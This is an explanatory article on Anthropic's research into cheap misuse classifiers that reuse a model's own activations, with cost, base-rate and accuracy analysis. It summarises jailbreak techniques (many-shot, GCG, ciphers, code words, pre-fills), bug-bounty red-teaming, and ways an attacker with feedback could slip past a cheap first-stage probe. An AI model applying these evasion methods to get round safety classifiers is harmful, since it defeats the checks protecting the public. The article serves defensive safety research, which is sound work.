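# Anthropic's low-cost misuse classifiers built from a model's own activations

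## Why checking every prompt for misuse is expensive

A misuse classifier reads the messages between users and an AI model and flags those that request or contain dangerous help, such as instructions for making a weapon. Anthropic, which develops the Claude language models, uses these classifiers to guard its products. An accurate classifier is usually a language model itself, so the company pays for a second model to read text that the first is already reading, and nearly all of that text is harmless. In 2025, a group of Anthropic researchers tried a cheaper design. The model that answers the user, which they call the policy model, processes the whole prompt before it writes a word, and their classifiers start from the results of that processing instead of the raw text.

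### Activations and jailbreaks

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector (a long list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer updates every vector using the vectors for earlier tokens, so a vector that at first represents only the word "culture" may come to encode that the text is about growing bacteria. After the last layer, the model computes a probability for each possible next token, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The vectors the layers produce, one for each token at each layer, are the model's activations. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes them as intermediate computations that the model uses and then discards.

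Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets it to help anyway. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic's announcement of its first system, describes some jailbreaks that flood the model with a very long prompt and others that write the request in erratic capital letters. Other jailbreaks set up a role-play or replace the name of a nerve agent with "water".

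*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025), the paper behind that announcement, focuses mainly on universal jailbreaks, which work on most questions in a domain. An untrained person who wants to make a chemical weapon needs correct, detailed answers to a long series of questions, and usually cannot tell a wrong answer from a right one. A jailbreak that works once would be of little use to them, but one that works nearly every time would effectively give them a model with no safeguards.

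Developers routinely collect successful attacks and train models to refuse them, but this has not been enough. Models trained this way remain open to many-shot jailbreaking, which fills the prompt with invented dialogues in which an assistant complies, and to GCG, an automated search for strings of characters that make a refusal less likely. When Sharma and colleagues tried this kind of training, what the model learned did not transfer reliably from one format to another, such as from text to code.

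In a later test by the same researchers, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with only its refusal training blocked 14% of jailbreak attempts. These were strong attacks, because the researchers had discarded every prompt that failed to draw a harmful answer from a model without safety training and had deliberately included many of the most effective known techniques. The model would presumably block a much larger share of plain harmful requests. But a determined person would use strong attacks, and Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, still call safety training brittle and treat an external monitor as the second layer of defence.

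### The first Constitutional Classifiers

Sharma and colleagues' system starts from what they call a constitution, a list of rules in ordinary language for what the classifier should block and what it should allow. Their chemical-weapons version forbids content on topics such as acquiring restricted chemicals, purifying them and scaling up production, and permits content on common medications, household chemicals and high-school chemistry. The rules include permitted content because a classifier that has only learned what to block tends to also block harmless requests close to the forbidden topics.

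The constitution then drives the production of training data:

1. A "helpful-only" model, meaning one that Anthropic has trained to be helpful but not to refuse, writes queries across all the categories in the constitution.
2. The same kind of model writes harmful and harmless answers to them, and another model filters out any refusals that slipped in.
3. Automated transformations translate and paraphrase the examples or wrap them in known jailbreak techniques.
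4. A further model invents new attacks from descriptions of existing ones.

The researchers also add ordinary harmless queries. People label almost none of the data by hand, so the developer can cover a new danger by rewriting the rules and regenerating the data.

Sharma and colleagues used the data to train two language models as classifiers. The input classifier gives one verdict on the user's prompt. The output classifier reads the policy model's answer as it appears and estimates at every token how likely the full answer is to be harmful. If the estimate passes a threshold, the system cuts the answer off. The output classifier does not have the prompt, so attackers could get past it by telling the model to reply in a cipher or a private code. The researchers therefore trained the input classifier to block prompts that try to set up such a code.

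To test a prototype, Anthropic invited 405 people to attack it through a bug-bounty programme that offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. About 183 actively took part, spending an estimated 3,000 hours or more. Participants had to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, each with at least half the detail an unrestricted model would give. They submitted 113 reports, none of which showed a jailbreak that met this standard on all ten questions.

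The prototype also refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, which made it unusable as a product. An improved version, with smaller classifiers and a fuller list of permitted content, cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4% in automated tests on chemical weapons, but the bug-bounty participants never attacked this version. In a public demonstration in February 2025, the guarded model withstood attacks for five days before one of the 339 participants found a universal jailbreak that worked on all eight questions.

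### What the classifiers cost

The improved system raised the cost of running the model by 23.7% and the share of conversations refused by 0.38 percentage points. Sharma and colleagues judged that it could still be deployed. A year later, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, a paper on the successor system, that both increases had limited how widely the first system could be deployed.

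The researchers calculated the 23.7% from a sample of 1,000 Claude.ai exchanges, pricing the tokens the classifiers read at Anthropic's own rates. A prompt here is everything the model has to read, which can include long documents and the earlier conversation. Prompts averaged about 19,323 tokens and answers about 607. The input classifier has to read the whole prompt, while the output classifier reads only the answer. Both are versions of the same small model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, and cost the same per token, so checking prompts accounts for about 97% of the extra cost.

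A smaller classifier costs less to run but misses more attacks. Sharma and colleagues trained classifiers from models of five sizes and found that robustness rose consistently with size. According to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), a paper on safeguards for Google's Gemini models, monitoring everything with a model as capable as the policy model could cost double the original bill.

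The 0.38-point rise in refusals is less certain. It amounts to 19 extra refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations, and Anthropic notes that the difference was not statistically significant. The true increase could be much smaller or somewhat larger. Even an increase that looks small can be a problem because misuse is rare.

### Why rare misuse demands a low false positive rate

At a given threshold, a classifier's true positive rate is the share of harmful inputs it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of harmless inputs it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both, so a developer who catches more misuse this way also flags more innocent users.

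Suppose that one prompt in 100,000 is harmful, and that a classifier catches every harmful prompt with a false positive rate of 0.1%. Out of ten million prompts, 100 are harmful, and the classifier flags all of them. It also flags 0.1% of the 9,999,900 harmless ones, which is about 10,000. There are then about 100 false alarms for each real case, from a classifier that is right 99.9% of the time. In general, if p is the share of prompts that are harmful, the number of false alarms per real detection is

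(false positive rate × (1 − p)) / (true positive rate × p).

If the classifier in the example caught only half of the harmful prompts, the ratio of false alarms to real cases would double to 200 to 1. The false positive rate can change this ratio much more. Even a classifier that caught every harmful prompt would need a false positive rate of 0.001%, a hundred times lower than in the example, to produce only one false alarm per real case. If the 0.38-point rise in refusals held across the same ten million prompts, there would be about 38,000 extra refusals, compared with 100 harmful requests.

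The figure of one in 100,000 is only an illustration, and nobody outside the companies knows the true rate. The available evidence suggests that requests for help with weapons are very rare. *Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons* (Pearl, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal story that "hundreds" of people worldwide were known to have asked OpenAI's chatbot in the summer of 2025 how to make poisons or bioweapons, with most of the queries about poisons. That count leaves out anyone who went unnoticed, but ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, so the true number could be many times higher and still be a tiny share of the traffic.

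The base-rate fallacy is the mistake of judging a detector by its accuracy and forgetting how rare its target is. Test sets make this mistake easy because their builders fill them with harmful examples. Pramod and colleagues avoid the F1 score, a common accuracy measure, because it shifts with the share of harmful cases in the test. They instead report how much misuse a monitor catches while its false positive rate stays below 10%. That is a sensible way to compare monitors, but a 10% rate would produce 10,000 false alarms per real case in the example above. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), another benchmark for monitors, corrects for the base rate directly and assumes that 8% of cases are bad, which is 8,000 times the rate in the example. Even at that higher rate, none of the models it evaluated kept both missed cases and false alarms low enough for reliable use.

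A developer therefore needs a classifier that is very accurate at very low false positive rates, which favors a large model. But the classifier also has to run on every prompt, which is cheaper with a small model.

### The 2025 study

*Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* tries to ease this conflict. Six of its nine authors (Hoagy Cunningham, Alwin Peng, Linda Petrini, Euan Ong, Mrinank Sharma and Jerry Wei) had also worked on the first Constitutional Classifiers. The other three are Vladimir Mikulik, Fabien Roger and Misha Wagner. The study appeared in June 2025 on Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog*, whose index lists it as *Model-Internals Classifiers*. The blog publishes research notes and early findings that the team does not think warrant a full publication, and the study is best read as work of that kind.

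Anthropic tested whether a classifier can re-use the policy model's activations and still detect misuse about as well as a separate model that reads the prompt from scratch. The tests covered only requests for information about biological weapons. A copy of the policy model with only its last layer retrained did slightly better than a separate classifier that uses about 25% as much compute as the policy model. A linear probe, which is little more than a weighted sum of activations, matched a separate classifier about 2% of the policy model's size and needed almost no extra compute.

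The first Constitutional Classifiers checked both prompts and answers, but Cunningham and colleagues classified only prompts. One reason is that a prompt classifier receives exactly the same text as the policy model. A token's activations depend on all the text before it, so two models can share them only if both have processed the same text. The original output classifier received answers without their prompts, and the policy model never computes activations for an answer on its own. Using only prompts also allows a direct comparison with separate classifiers, because every method works from the same input. The other reason is that input tokens make up the vast majority of the tokens a model processes, as the Claude.ai sample showed, so reducing the cost of checking them matters most.

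Checking only the prompt is less effective than also checking the answer, because a prompt classifier has to decide before any of the answer exists. Sharma and colleagues estimated how much the second check helps, using a sample of prompts from their bug-bounty programme. With refusal training alone, about 14% of those attacks succeeded. Adding an input classifier reduced this to 2%, and adding an output classifier as well reduced it to 0.5%.

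## Building a classifier from the model's own activations

### The training data

Cunningham and colleagues trained every classifier in their 2025 study on the same set of about 70,000 prompts, half of them attempts to obtain information about building biological weapons. Claude 3.5 models wrote the whole set from a constitution, and the researchers describe it as an early version of the data used for the first Constitutional Classifiers. Each classifier made one pass through the prompts in batches of 32, or about 2,200 updates.

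Automated transformations like those in the first system disguise the prompts, in some cases with a cipher or a pre-fill (text that a user places at the start of the model's answer for the model to continue). Sharma and colleagues also applied several transformations to one example. The prompt's meaning and label stay the same, so the classifier learns to recognise a request even when it is disguised in an unfamiliar way.

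Because the training set is split evenly between harmful and harmless prompts, the classifier's score estimates the probability that a prompt is harmful, assuming half of all prompts are. Suppose again that the real share is one in 100,000, and that real prompts otherwise resemble the training ones. A prompt with a score of 0.9 then has only about a one in 11,000 chance of being harmful. A developer therefore has to set the threshold by measuring false positives on realistic traffic, instead of flagging everything above 0.5.

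A classifier trained on synthetic prompts can also learn quirks of the model that wrote them. In *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers* (2024), Bricken, Marcus and colleagues trained bioweapons classifiers on a model's activations. They found that instructions about academic formatting, such as a word count, appeared mostly in the harmless half of their synthetic data. When they separately added each of three such passages to 300 harmful prompts from the training set, almost all of the 900 resulting prompts were classified as harmless. It is therefore worth checking synthetic training data for patterns like this one.

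### The linear probe

A linear probe multiplies each number in an activation vector by a learned weight, adds up the results and turns the sum into a score between 0 and 1:

p = σ(w · f(h) + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Here h is the activations at one layer, with one vector per token. The pooling function f reduces them to a single vector, w holds the weights, and the bias b shifts every score up or down. The sum inside the brackets is the logit. The sigmoid function σ turns a logit of 0 into a score of 0.5, a large positive logit into a score near 1, and a large negative logit into a score near 0. The 2025 blog post prints b outside the sigmoid, apparently by mistake, since scores could then fall below 0 or exceed 1. *Constitutional Classifiers++* and *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* both put it inside.

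Logistic regression, a standard statistical method, finds the weights and the bias. It minimises the average over the training prompts of

−y log p − (1 − y) log(1 − p),

where y is 1 for a harmful prompt and 0 for a harmless one. This loss punishes confident mistakes most. A harmless prompt with a score of 0.5 adds 0.69 to the total, while one with a score of 0.99 adds 4.6. Only w and b change during training, and the policy model stays as it is.

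Cunningham and colleagues rescaled the activations to an overall mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. They used L2 regularisation, which adds a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared weights and so discourages the probe from relying on a few very large weights. After trying different powers of ten on similar data, they set the penalty's strength to 10,000 for probes trained on averaged activations and 100 for probes that read a single token.

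The developer also has to choose a layer. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) tested candidate layers on held-out data and chose layer 31 of 80 in Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. The Gemini researchers used a layer from the middle of their model.

### Turning many tokens into one score

A prompt may contain thousands of tokens, each with its own vector, but the classifier has to produce one verdict. The three probes in the 2025 study differ in how they turn those vectors into a verdict.

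The mean probe averages the vectors of all the tokens and scores the average, so the developer needs to store only one vector per prompt for training. Averaging works well when the evidence is spread through the text. McKenzie and colleagues used probes to detect conversations in which a model's answer could have serious consequences, and got better results from the mean than from the highest-scoring token or stretch of tokens. They think this is because such a judgement often depends on the whole conversation. But a request for weapons information can be one sentence in a long document, where it hardly changes the average.

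The EMA probe is meant to fix this. It uses the weights of the mean probe without further training, but applies them to each token separately, which gives a score s_t for the token at position t. It then smooths the scores with an exponential moving average:

EMA_t = 0.5 × s_t + 0.5 × EMA_(t−1), starting from EMA_0 = 0.

The final score is the highest value the average reaches anywhere in the prompt. With a smoothing factor of 0.5, which did best in preliminary experiments, the current token counts for half of the average, the one before it for a quarter, and so on.

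An example with invented numbers shows the difference. Suppose that a prompt has 1,000 tokens, of which 995 have a logit of −4 and five consecutive ones, somewhere in the middle, have a logit of 3. Because the probe is linear, scoring the average vector is the same as averaging the logits:

(995 × (−4) + 5 × 3) / 1,000 = −3.965.

The sigmoid turns this into a score of about 0.02, almost exactly what the prompt would get without the five suspicious tokens.

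For the EMA probe, a logit of −4 gives a token score of 0.018 and a logit of 3 gives 0.953. The moving average stays at 0.018 until the suspicious passage, then climbs over the five tokens to 0.49, 0.72, 0.84, 0.89 and 0.92. The score for the whole prompt is 0.92. A single isolated token with a logit of 3 would raise the average only to 0.49 before it fell back. Even a much higher logit could not raise it much above 0.5, because the sigmoid caps each token's score at 1 before the smoothing.

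Smoothing the logits and applying the sigmoid at the end, as the Gemini researchers do in their version of the EMA probe, removes that cap and so gives less protection against isolated extreme values. In the example, the five tokens would then produce a score of 0.94 and a single one 0.38, but a lone token with a logit of 20 would push the score above 0.99.

The EMA probe needs the heavy regularisation because it applies weights fitted on averages to single tokens. Averaging evens out much of the variation between tokens, so weights that give moderate scores on averages can give extreme ones on individual tokens. Cunningham and colleagues report that a weaker penalty could cause numerical problems. *Constitutional Classifiers++* later trained probes directly on smoothed token scores. Taking the highest value also makes false alarms more likely on long harmless prompts, because they contain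 more tokens that could trigger one. This happened when Google DeepMind tried the design on very long prompts.

For the suffix probe, the system adds a question to the end of the prompt asking whether the text contains harmful biological information. The probe reads the policy model's activations at the last token of the question. By then the model has processed both the prompt and the question, so that one vector should contain the evidence it has gathered about the answer. The probe always reads the last token of the same question, even when the user has pre-filled part of the model's reply.

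Cunningham and colleagues cite Bricken and colleagues to support reading activations at a fixed position, but those results were mixed. Reading the last token worked better on prompts written by people, while taking the highest activations across the whole prompt worked better on synthetic ones. The evidence for adding a question is more direct. In *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*, Tillman and Mossing (2025) tested this at OpenAI on a version of GPT-4o, with tasks such as detecting harassment and wrong answers. Probes with a question outperformed probes without one, especially when training examples were few or the test texts differed from the training texts. Tillman and Mossing recommend the method to developers who have the extra computing power.

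The question has to come after the prompt so that the prompt's activations stay unchanged. The model stores the parts of those activations used to process later tokens in the key-value cache, so it only has to process the new tokens. A question at the beginning would change the activations for everything after it, and the model would have to process the whole prompt a second time.

### Retrained-layer classifiers

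A retrained-layer classifier does some computation of its own, while a probe can only use what a layer has already computed. The developer copies the last layer or layers of the policy model and trains the copy to classify prompts. The lower layers run once for each prompt, and their output goes to both the original last layers, which generate the answer, and the copy.

The branch has to start near the end of the model to save much computation. When a developer changes one layer, every later layer in the classifier receives a different input and has to run separately. LoRA, a popular way of retraining a model, adds small adjustments throughout its layers. In *Disentangled Safety Adapters Enable Efficient Guardrails and Flexible Inference-Time Alignment*, Krishna, Cheng and colleagues (2025) point out that these adjustments change all the intermediate activations, so a classifier made this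 way has to run the whole model again.

*Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022) describes an earlier branch that DeepMind used for its chatbot Sparrow. DeepMind kept the bottom 64 layers of a language model fixed and trained only the top 16 to answer "Yes" or "No" when asked whether the chatbot had broken a rule. The chatbot and the models that judged it could then share the fixed layers, which saved memory.

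Cunningham and colleagues also tried much shorter branches, with 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 retrained layers. Early experiments had shown that probes stayed accurate on activations from late in the model, which suggested that a few layers would be enough to classify those activations. The branch's input is the prompt followed by a suffix of just over 90 words. The suffix includes a warning that harmful content may be hidden behind code words, such as "cake recipe" for "anthrax", and an instruction to flag only clearly suspicious content. It ends with the opening words of an answer, "The dialog was", which the branch learns to continue with "harmful" or "not". The study's standalone classifiers learned the same task.

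The researchers set the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the weights, in inverse proportion to the number of layers they trained. If they retrained the last 10% of the layers, for instance, they used ten times the rate for the full model. In trials on smaller datasets, this rule gave rates close to the best ones. The best rate depended strongly on the number of layers, but less so with small batches, so they chose a batch size of 32 to limit the harm from a poorly chosen rate.

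Cunningham and colleagues give three reasons against training the policy model itself to recognise and resist misuse, though this would be simpler and need no extra computation. The training could make the model worse at other things, and it would make weaknesses harder to patch and complicate an already complex training process. Krishna and colleagues, who work at Apple, similarly argue that a company relying on the model's own training has to retrain and release the whole model when someone finds a new attack. They add that safety training changes the model's behavior on every input, including harmless ones, and often makes it somewhat worse at ordinary tasks.

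With a branch, the developer can replace the classifier at any time without changing the policy model's answers to prompts that pass the check. But each new version of the policy model produces different activations, so the developer has to retrain the branch or probe every time, whereas a standalone classifier can carry over.

### What each design costs

The study measures computation in floating-point operations (FLOPs), the additions and multiplications that a model performs. The policy model in the tests was the largest of five models in the Claude 3 Sonnet family, and the other four served as standalone classifiers. The percentages below give each classifier's extra computation as a share of the policy model's.

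| Classifier | Extra computation | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|
| Mean probe | 0.1% | illustrative |
| EMA probe | 0.1% | illustrative |
| Suffix probe | 3% | approximate |
| One retrained layer | 4.25% | illustrative |
| Standalone, extra small (XS) | 0.6% | approximate |
| Standalone, small (S) | 2% | approximate |
| Standalone, medium (M) | 9% | approximate |
| Standalone, large (L) | 25% | approximate |

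How much compute the mean probe, the EMA probe and the retrained layer actually use depends on architectural details that Anthropic keeps confidential, so the researchers used plausible numbers instead.

For the probes, 0.1% is probably far too high an estimate. *Constitutional Classifiers++* calculates that a probe reading every layer of Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model with 27 billion weights, needs about 377,000 FLOPs per token. The model itself needs about two FLOPs per weight, or 54 billion per token, so the probe adds less than 0.001%. Even a standalone classifier with only 4 billion weights would need about 8 billion FLOPs per token, over 20,000 times as many as the probe. The EMA adds almost nothing, since the system only has to store the current average and the highest value so far.

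A suffix adds proportionally more compute to a shorter prompt. The 90-word suffix is perhaps 130 tokens, which is about 3% of a 4,300-token prompt. It would be less than 1% of the average Claude.ai prompt of about 19,000 tokens, but it would more than double the number of tokens to process for a 100-token prompt. The 3% figure is therefore too low for a company with many short prompts. Each further kind of misuse with its own question also needs another suffix, whereas another mean or EMA probe needs only another set of weights.

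The 4.25% for one retrained layer appears to be 3% for the suffix plus 1.25% for the layer, which would be one layer of an 80-layer model. If so, 16 retrained layers would come to about 23%, nearly as much as the large standalone classifier.

### Which designs add delay

A classifier that does more computation does not always make users wait longer for the first word of an answer. The mean and EMA probes can score the prompt while the policy model reads it. A suffix can be processed only after the model has read the prompt, and it needs a further pass through the same model, so the suffix probe and the retrained-layer classifier can both delay the answer. A standalone classifier may do far more computation in total without adding any delay, because it runs in parallel with the policy model and is smaller, so it can finish first. A two-stage cascade adds delay only for prompts that go on to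 the more compute-intensive classifier.

Even a probe takes slightly more time in practice than you would expect from its FLOPs. *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026) describes a detector that reads a served model's activations. Running it on the prompt lengthened the wait for the first token by 0.86% to 2.25%, and running it on the answer slowed each later token by less than 0.5%. *PGuard* (2026) reports that a more elaborate detector from Alibaba had a total overhead of 0.82% to 2.26% on a model with 122 billion weights. Much of the delay came from coordination, because a graphics processor needs a separate instruction for each small operation and can stand idle while the system moves results to the main processor.

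A moving average can slow the system further if it is computed one token at a time, because the policy model reads all the tokens of a prompt in parallel. PGuard's developers avoided this by writing each average as a weighted sum of earlier values, which the processor can calculate for many positions at once. The same method would work for the EMA probe. With a smoothing factor of 0.5, the last ten tokens carry 99.9% of the weight, so each sum can be short.

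Cunningham and colleagues also expect re-use to reduce delay when a classifier checks answers instead of prompts. Probes and retrained layers could judge each token while the policy model is still writing, whereas a standalone classifier always runs at least one step behind because it has to wait for each token before processing it.

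## Measuring detection against cost

### The test prompts

To measure how much accuracy the classifiers lose when they use less compute, Cunningham and colleagues ran every design on the same set of about 6,500 harmful prompts and several sets of harmless ones, all held out of training.

About 4,000 of the harmful prompts come from a fixed list of dangerous biology questions. The researchers disguised them with automated transformations, including some not used in the classifiers' training. People wrote the other 2,500 while attacking the first Constitutional Classifiers. The researchers kept only those whose answers the output classifier had flagged as harmful. These prompts are difficult because each had apparently got past a model's refusal training, but some of the classifier's labels are probably wrong.

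The harmless prompts include OR-Bench, a public collection of requests that models tend to refuse even though a safe answer exists. In one example from *OR-Bench* (2024), a shop owner asks which shoplifting methods to look out for. Ordinary users write few prompts like this, so Cunningham and colleagues expect much higher false positive rates in the test than on typical traffic. The test is therefore better for comparing classifiers than for predicting how many real users a classifier would wrongly flag.

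### Why ordinary AUROC misleads

Each threshold gives a classifier a different pair of true and false positive rates. Plotting these pairs produces a curve, and the area under it, the AUROC, is a common summary of accuracy. It equals the chance that a random harmful prompt scores higher than a random harmless one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect classifier gets 1.

AUROC gives little weight to false positive rates below 1%, which make up only a hundredth of the area under the curve. Suppose one classifier catches no harmful prompts at false positive rates below 1% and all of them at higher rates. Its AUROC is 0.99, yet it is useless to a developer who can tolerate a false positive rate of only 0.1%. A second classifier catches 90% of harmful prompts at every false positive rate up to 10%, then improves steadily to 100%. It is far more useful to that developer, but its AUROC is only about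 0.945.

Real detectors show the same problem. Llorente-Saguer (2026), in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, compared three ways of fitting a detector to the activations of 12 small open models. Their average AUROCs were similar, at 0.962, 0.975 and 0.982, but at a false positive rate of 1% they caught 61%, 71% and 80% of harmful prompts. A standalone safety classifier with 9 billion weights had an AUROC of 0.94 and caught only 30% at that rate.

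Cunningham and colleagues instead used log-space AUROC, which puts the false positive rate on a logarithmic scale and counts only the range from 0.001 to 0.1 (0.1% to 10%). Scaled so that a perfect classifier gets 1, it is

(1 / ln 100) × ∫ TPR d(ln FPR), taken from FPR = 0.001 to FPR = 0.1,

where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. This is an average true positive rate in which the stretch from 0.1% to 1% counts as much as the stretch from 1% to 10%. The first classifier in the example would get 0.5 and the second 0.9.

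The researchers could have reported the true positive rate at one low false positive rate, but they considered that too noisy. In a test with 10,000 harmless prompts, for instance, the ten highest-scoring prompts would determine the threshold for a 0.1% rate. Averaging over a range of false positive rates makes the result depend less on a few odd prompts.

Even this metric doesn't cover the false-positive rates a developer may need, which can be well below 0.1%, because at that rate false alarms can still far outnumber real cases. The upper half of the range, from 1% to 10%, matters mainly for the first stage of a cascade, which can flag several percent of harmless prompts because a better classifier rechecks them.

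### How the classifiers ranked

The table compares each design that reuses activations with the standalone classifiers closest to it in log-space AUROC. The costs come from the study and are partly illustrative.

| Classifier | Extra computation | Accuracy compared with standalone classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| One retrained layer | 4.25% | about level with the large one (25%) |
| EMA probe | 0.1% | between small (2%) and medium (9%) |
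| Suffix probe | 3% | between small (2%) and medium (9%) |
| Mean probe | 0.1% | below the extra-small one (0.6%) |

According to the blog post's summary, the retrained layer performs slightly better than the large standalone classifier, but according to its results section, the two perform similarly. It is safer to treat them as tied, which would still be a good result for the retrained layer because it uses about a sixth of the computation. The retrained layer also performed nearly as well as a copy of the policy model with every layer retrained.

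The EMA and mean probes share their weights, so the large gap between them comes entirely from how they combine the tokens. The suffix probe was no more accurate than the EMA probe, and its assumed cost was about 30 times as high.

Retraining more than one layer brought no clear gain, as any improvement was small enough to be noise between training runs. Classifiers with up to 16 retrained layers still performed slightly worse than the fully retrained model. For a developer who copies this design, one layer is a reasonable starting point.

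*Beyond Linear Probes* (2025) offers some independent support for probes. In its preliminary experiments, probes detected harmful prompts better than GPT-4o mini, Claude 3 Haiku, o3-mini and some smaller safety classifiers. But the three language models received only a written instruction, while the probes had training examples, so the comparison with those models was easier for the probes than the one with Anthropic's trained classifiers.

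### Why a worse validation loss went with better detection

The retrained-layer classifiers had validation losses similar to those of much smaller standalone models, but were far better at detecting the disguised prompts and real attacks in the test. Cunningham and colleagues measured validation loss on the last 100 batches of training data, about 3,200 prompts. Training made only one pass through the data, so the classifier had not trained on any of these prompts before its loss on them was measured.

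The researchers attribute this to the retrained layers building on a larger model, whose representations carry over better to unfamiliar prompts. A small model with all its weights retrained can fit the synthetic training prompts closely, but some of what it learns may apply only to those prompts. Word-count instructions peculiar to the training data misled the classifiers of Bricken and colleagues in this way.

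Part of the gap could also arise because loss depends on the exact scores, while log-space AUROC depends only on their order. A classifier that gave every harmful prompt 0.6 and every harmless one 0.4 would have a fairly high loss of 0.51 and still separate the two groups perfectly. Performance on attacks in formats missing from the training data is a better guide for choosing a design than validation loss, which would have led a developer to reject one of the best classifiers in the study.

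### Two-stage cascades

A cascade can combine the low cost of a probe with the accuracy of a large classifier. In the study's version, the first stage scores every prompt and treats those below a threshold as harmless. The rest go to the second stage, a fully retrained copy of the policy model, which decides. The cost is

C_total = C_1 + f × C_2,

where C_1 and C_2 are the costs of the two stages and f is the share of harmless prompts that the first stage passes on. Harmful prompts are too rare to affect the cost.

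The second stage uses as much computation as the policy model. With a total budget of 5% of that computation, the EMA probe uses 0.1% and leaves enough to escalate 4.9% of harmless traffic. One retrained layer uses 4.25%, which leaves enough to escalate only 0.75%. The retrained layer is more accurate, but to send a harmful prompt to the second stage, it has to rank that prompt above 99.25% of harmless ones, while the EMA probe has to rank it above only 95.1%. This helps explain why the EMA probe was the best first stage at budgets below 5%.

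Using little compute would not have been enough on its own. The extra-small standalone classifier could escalate 4.4% of harmless traffic on the same compute budget, nearly as much as the EMA probe, but it is less accurate. Prompt length also matters, because most of the 4.25% appears to come from processing the added question. On prompts as long as the Claude.ai average, one retrained layer might use about 2% and could then escalate about 3% of harmless traffic.

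At larger compute budgets, the retrained layer generally did better than the probes. Both kinds of first stage outperformed small standalone models across the range of budgets. Compared with running the full classifier on everything, the EMA probe and the single retrained layer each cut compute more than tenfold without a significant loss of accuracy.

Some cascades scored slightly higher than the second stage alone, even though the weaker first stage can only remove prompts that the stronger one would otherwise have checked. Cunningham and colleagues think this is because the two stages make different mistakes. Suppose the second stage alone catches 90% of harmful prompts and wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless ones, and the first stage passes on 99% of harmful prompts and 5% of harmless ones. If their errors are independent, the cascade catches 89.1% of harmful prompts and flags 0.025% of harmless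 ones. The developer can then lower the second stage's threshold so that the cascade catches more than 90% of harmful prompts, with fewer false alarms than the second stage alone originally had.

If the first stage also wrongly flagged every harmless prompt that the second stage did, the cascade would not lower the false positive rate below 0.5%. Real classifiers fall in between. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham and colleagues later found that probes and separately trained classifiers pick up partly different signals, which fits this explanation.

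At high thresholds, the simple design can do worse than the first stage alone. The second stage cannot recover a prompt that the first stage wrongly dismisses. The researchers suggest combining both stages' scores, or using the first stage to decide clear cases in either direction and escalating only the uncertain ones.

### Untested attacks and undertrained rivals

The most serious limitation is that nobody attacked these classifiers directly. The people who wrote the red-teaming prompts were attacking Claude 3.5 models and knew nothing about the new classifiers, which used Claude 3 Sonnet models. An attacker with feedback from a classifier could search for prompts that it misses. In a cascade, a prompt that reliably gets a low score from the first stage, which uses less compute, never reaches the second. A classifier that loses little accuracy on the fixed test could therefore lose much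 more under attack.

Probes might be more vulnerable to direct attack than standalone classifiers, because they rely on the model the attacker is trying to mislead. Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, looked for this dependence in 15 open models, using reworded and disguised prompts. Detectors that read activations just before the reply caught 44% of harmful prompts, compared with 32% for the models' own refusals at the same false positive rate. But the detectors' scores largely followed each model's decision to refuse, so they would help least when a jailbreak has made the model fully willing to answer.

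Activations at the end of the user's request depended much less on that decision, but linear probes on them did only about as well as classifiers trained on sentence embeddings, which are numerical summaries of a text from a separate small model. This is some evidence that a large model's activations don't always carry over better to unfamiliar prompts. Mishra and colleagues covered many kinds of harmful request and did not test Claude, so a bioweapons probe trained on 70,000 examples may well do better.

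The comparison may also be unfair to standalone classifiers. Anthropic trained each small model on an amount of data proportional to its size. A company could train a small model for much longer, or use distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a large one. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that either could make small models compare more favourably. Even so, a standalone classifier would have to improve a great deal to compete with a probe that adds almost no computation.

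### Google DeepMind's test on very long prompts

Google DeepMind tested the EMA probe in another domain and on far longer prompts. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (January 2026) used probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. These requests are difficult to detect because they can closely resemble the everyday work of programmers and security staff.

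The researchers trained most of their probes on about 3,200 prompts, nearly all of them short. They made long test prompts by surrounding a request with code from public repositories. The harmless ones averaged more than 900,000 tokens, close to Gemini's limit. They set each probe's threshold on separate validation prompts, none of them long.

The paper's results table lists the EMA probe as "Linear Probe Rolling Exp". It compares this probe with the mean probe, the new probe that DeepMind selected for further tests, and Gemini 2.5 Flash prompted to act as a classifier.

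| Error | Mean probe | EMA probe | DeepMind's selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long attacks missed | 99.13% | 1.73% | 3.03% | 6.06% |
| Long harmless prompts flagged | 0.5% | 13.55% | 1.23% | 0.7% |
| Multi-turn attacks missed | 63.32% | 5.41% | 26.25% | 13.51% |
| Harmless multi-turn security talk flagged | 8.20% | 75.41% | 11.48% | 19.67% |
| Known jailbreaks missed | 70.48% | 2.95% | 2.41% | 8.74% |
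| Weighted error over all tests | 6.18% | 8.63% | 2.64% | 2.04% |

The mean probe missed nearly every long attack. The EMA probe caught almost all of them, but it also flagged more than one in eight of the long harmless prompts. It raised a false alarm on three out of four harmless conversations about security. All the error rates on those conversations are multiples of 1/61, which suggests there were only about 61 of them. If so, the false alarms rose from 5 to 46, which is far too much to be chance.

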